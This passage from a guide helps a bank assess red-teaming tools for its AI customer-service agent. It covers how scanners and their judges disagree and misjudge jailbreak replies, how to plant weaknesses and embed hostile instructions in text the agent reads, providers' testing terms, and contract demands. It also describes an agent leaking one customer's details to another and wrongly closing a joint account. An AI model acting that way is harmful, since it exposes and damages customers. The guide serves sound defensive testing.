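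The calculation assumes that the second tool is no more likely to find a weakness the first tool found than one it missed. Testing tools often break this assumption because they draw on the same published jailbreaks. Suppose shared attacks raise the overlap from 6 to 10 while the tools still find 20 and 15 weaknesses. The estimated total falls to 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, and only 5 weaknesses appear to be missing, although the agent is no safer. If two tools had identical attack sets, they would find the same 20 weaknesses and the formula would give a total of 20, as if there were no others.

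Even tools with separate attack sets tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which also makes the estimate too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the method substantially underestimated the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. With only two tools, the bank should probably treat the estimate of 50 as a minimum.

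The estimate can also be too high. If one testing tool mostly tests what the agent writes and the other mostly tests what the agent does with its own tools, they will share few findings even if both are thorough. The bank should apply the formula only to categories that both testing tools cover.

A user can't tell from the result when these assumptions fail. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used a related method with three logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them, in experiments where the true number was known. When simulated losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs couldn't record, the 95% range contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before.

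Planting weaknesses is more reliable because the bank knows what there is to find. In one experiment with software inspections, researchers put 15 to 29 known defects into each of four documents and counted how many the inspectors found. The bank could do the same in a test copy of its agent, for example by giving it access to a file it shouldn't see or deleting a rule from its instructions. If the bank plants 20 weaknesses and a tool finds 8, the tool has missed 60%. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, however.

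### How much do the tools disagree?

Researchers at Fujitsu made an early comparison of this kind with real tools. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four open-source tools against four language models with about 5,000 attack prompts. The tools were NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard, from the company of the same name. For jailbreaks, each tool's own judge reported these success rates:

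| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

More than half of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4o according to garak, but fewer than one in ten did according to PyRIT and Giskard. Three of the tools also rated Cohere's Command R as the most vulnerable model, while PyRIT rated it almost the safest.

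The tools sent different attacks, so each tool's result could be right for its own attack set. But the researchers labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found the judges wrong in up to 37% of cases. Some of the mistakes were crude. One judge classified a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had just said it was happy to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon that the judge's rule required. Judges that used a language model were more accurate, but one of them passed a reply that gave a refusal and then the forbidden advice, because it contained a refusal.

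All four models and tools are now old, but a newer study from Fujitsu suggests that the problem with judges remains. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 replies. They then re-scored the same replies using the language model Grok 4.1 in place of garak's default judges, which are mostly simple rules.

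Garak's default judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one that tests whether a model will support false claims. To find out which judge was right, the researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, which agreed with garak's default judges on 72% of replies and with Grok on 89%. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with people, though one researcher labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

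Garak's simple rules were more accurate than Grok in four categories, and a majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone. The cheapest improvement was to replace the judge only where the default did badly. Changing the first few judges raised accuracy from 72% to about 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan, while replacing all of them cost $5.25.

Security scanners for agent "skills", the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, disagree just as much. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) helps explain such results by showing that scanners look for different things. Among skills that the registry had judged malicious, the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged 73% and a scanner called SkillSpector flagged 7%, but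 SkillSpector raised most of the warnings about skills that were merely suspicious. These scanners inspect files and don't attack agents, so the numbers don't apply to red teaming. But they do suggest that tools often disagree because they check for different things, so the bank should find out what each tool covers before deciding that one of them is wrong.

### Test what only the bank has

No general-purpose tool comes with information about the bank's own products, customers and rules. A judge model can also make mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of conversation. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), two models with identical instructions looked for flaws in tests of AI agents. GPT-5.4 mistook the ordinary back-and-forth between a user and an agent for a leak of information that the agent shouldn't have had, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

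The bank should build a test copy of its agent with the same instructions, filters and tools as the real one, but with fictional customers. It can give each customer a unique account number. If a number appears in a conversation with anyone but its owner, the agent has leaked it, and no judge has to interpret the conversation. The bank can also check the agent's actions without relying on the agent's own report, by looking at whether the card is blocked or the money has moved.

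The tests should use the languages customers speak and mix them as customers do. They should also include hostile instructions in text the agent will read, such as the reference line of a payment or a letter a customer uploads.

Some of the most useful tests involve no attacker. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generates situations in which the user means no harm or is unclear, and the agent causes damage because it misunderstands a complicated situation. At the bank, a recently divorced customer might ask the agent to "close the old account" when there are two old accounts, one of them joint. If the agent closes the joint account, it harms the other account holder, who wasn't in the conversation. A tool that only sends attacks would miss this failure.

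If the agent gives one customer's balance to another in any of these tests, the bank has to fix the problem before launch, whether the overall ASR is 3% or 5%.

### Permission to test and to publish

This testing involves attacking a system that runs on another company's computers, so the bank should read that company's terms first. The terms differ more between the large cloud providers than one might expect.

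Microsoft encourages customers to try to break its AI systems' restrictions, including those in the system prompt (the standing instructions), as long as they stay within their own accounts. It forbids overloading its services, extracting model weights or training data, and accessing other customers' data. Anyone who finds a flaw in Microsoft's own services must report it and not probe further. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud don't need approval to run tests, but an outside tester needs the customer's written authorisation. Microsoft warns that its automatic abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate tests, so the bank should keep that authorisation at hand.

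Amazon's terms are harder to reconcile with red teaming. AWS allows customers to run ordinary security tests on certain services. But its AI policy forbids them "to intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality", which is the aim of a jailbreak test, and contains no stated exception for testing. The same policy requires customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as lending, to evaluate the risks and do suitable testing. Amazon probably doesn't intend to punish a bank for testing its own agent, since it sells tools for that purpose, but the bank should still get written permission.

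Under the AWS service terms of May 2026, customers may publish comparative tests if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test, to Amazon as well as to readers, and let Amazon test the customers' own products and publish the results. The first condition is good scientific practice, but it also shows Amazon the exact attacks, which it can then block before anyone repeats the test. The second condition might deter a competing software company, though it matters little to a bank.

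Amazon's terms for previews are stricter. Amazon owns customers' observations about its preview services and treats them as confidential. A customer who found that a preview of a testing tool missed half of all attacks apparently couldn't tell anyone without Amazon's agreement. Cloud companies often release new AI features as previews first, so this could silence criticism just when customers are deciding whether to adopt a tool.

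The model's developer may have its own rules on testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven large developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The companies' terms didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to national security. Some companies had suspended people who reported flaws. Developers may have changed their terms since then, so a customer should check the current ones.

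The Stanford brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for one in an open letter in March 2024. Many companies already give conventional security researchers this protection, and those researchers also have established rules for reporting flaws and some legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice. Microsoft offers a safe harbour for good-faith security testing.

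Criminals could claim to be researchers, but a company can deal with much of this risk by requiring testers to register, use their own accounts and report what they find. A safe harbour protects testers from punishment but doesn't provide transcripts, affordable access or the instructions a judge uses to grade answers. A bank needs those more often than it needs protection from a lawsuit.

### What to put in the contract

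A customer has the most influence before it signs. The bank should ask for the following, roughly in order of importance:

- **A full record.** The vendor provides every attack, reply, tool call and verdict, at least to named reviewers.
- **Permission to attack.** The bank and its chosen testers may try to defeat the safeguards on the bank's own systems, and the vendor won't suspend the account for it.
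- **Notice of changes.** The vendor announces changes to the judge, the attack set or the model in advance, and keeps the old judge available long enough to score the same replies with both.
- **Error rates.** The vendor states how often its judge misses harmful replies, by category and language, and how it measured this.
- **Results with and without guardrails.** The report gives both, using the same attacks.
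- **Freedom to share.** The bank may show results to regulators, insurers and other customers, and may publish them after giving the vendor a fixed time to fix any flaws. This should cover previews too.
- **Repairs.** The vendor fixes confirmed flaws in its own products by a deadline and pays for the retest.

Few vendors will accept the whole list. A large bank may get most of it, while a small firm will usually have to take the standard terms. The full record is the most valuable item because it lets the bank measure the judge's error rates itself. A confidentiality agreement can address a vendor's concern that its attack set will leak.

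### What a small customer can do

A small credit union with no security team can still do the most useful part of the check. Someone who knows the business reads 100 randomly chosen replies that the judge scored as safe, which takes less than two hours at a minute each. If several are harmful, the vendor's score is wrong and the credit union has examples to prove it. If none are, the sample rules out a very bad judge, but up to about 3% of the passed replies could still be harmful. In a scan like the bank's, with 970 passed replies, that would be as many as 29 missed attacks.

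A second tool needn't cost much either. NVIDIA's scanner, garak, is free and designed for people without a background in machine learning. In the study by Erez and colleagues, the target model's replies cost less than $15 per scan, and using a better judge for every category added about $5. The cost will vary with the model and the number of attacks. Among the commercial platforms that Agent Security Index lists, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It has a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. Enkrypt, too, sells guardrails alongside its tests.

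The credit union should also create two fictional customers, log in as one, and spend an hour trying to get the other's details, in every language its members commonly use. This requires no special software, and it tests for the failure members would probably mind most.

Small customers could do more together. If 20 credit unions used the same vendor's judge and each labelled 50 replies, they would have 1,000 labels, enough to measure the judge's error rates far more precisely than any of them could alone. A trade association could collect the labels, keep a private set of banking tests that vendors can't train on, and negotiate for the full record on behalf of its members.
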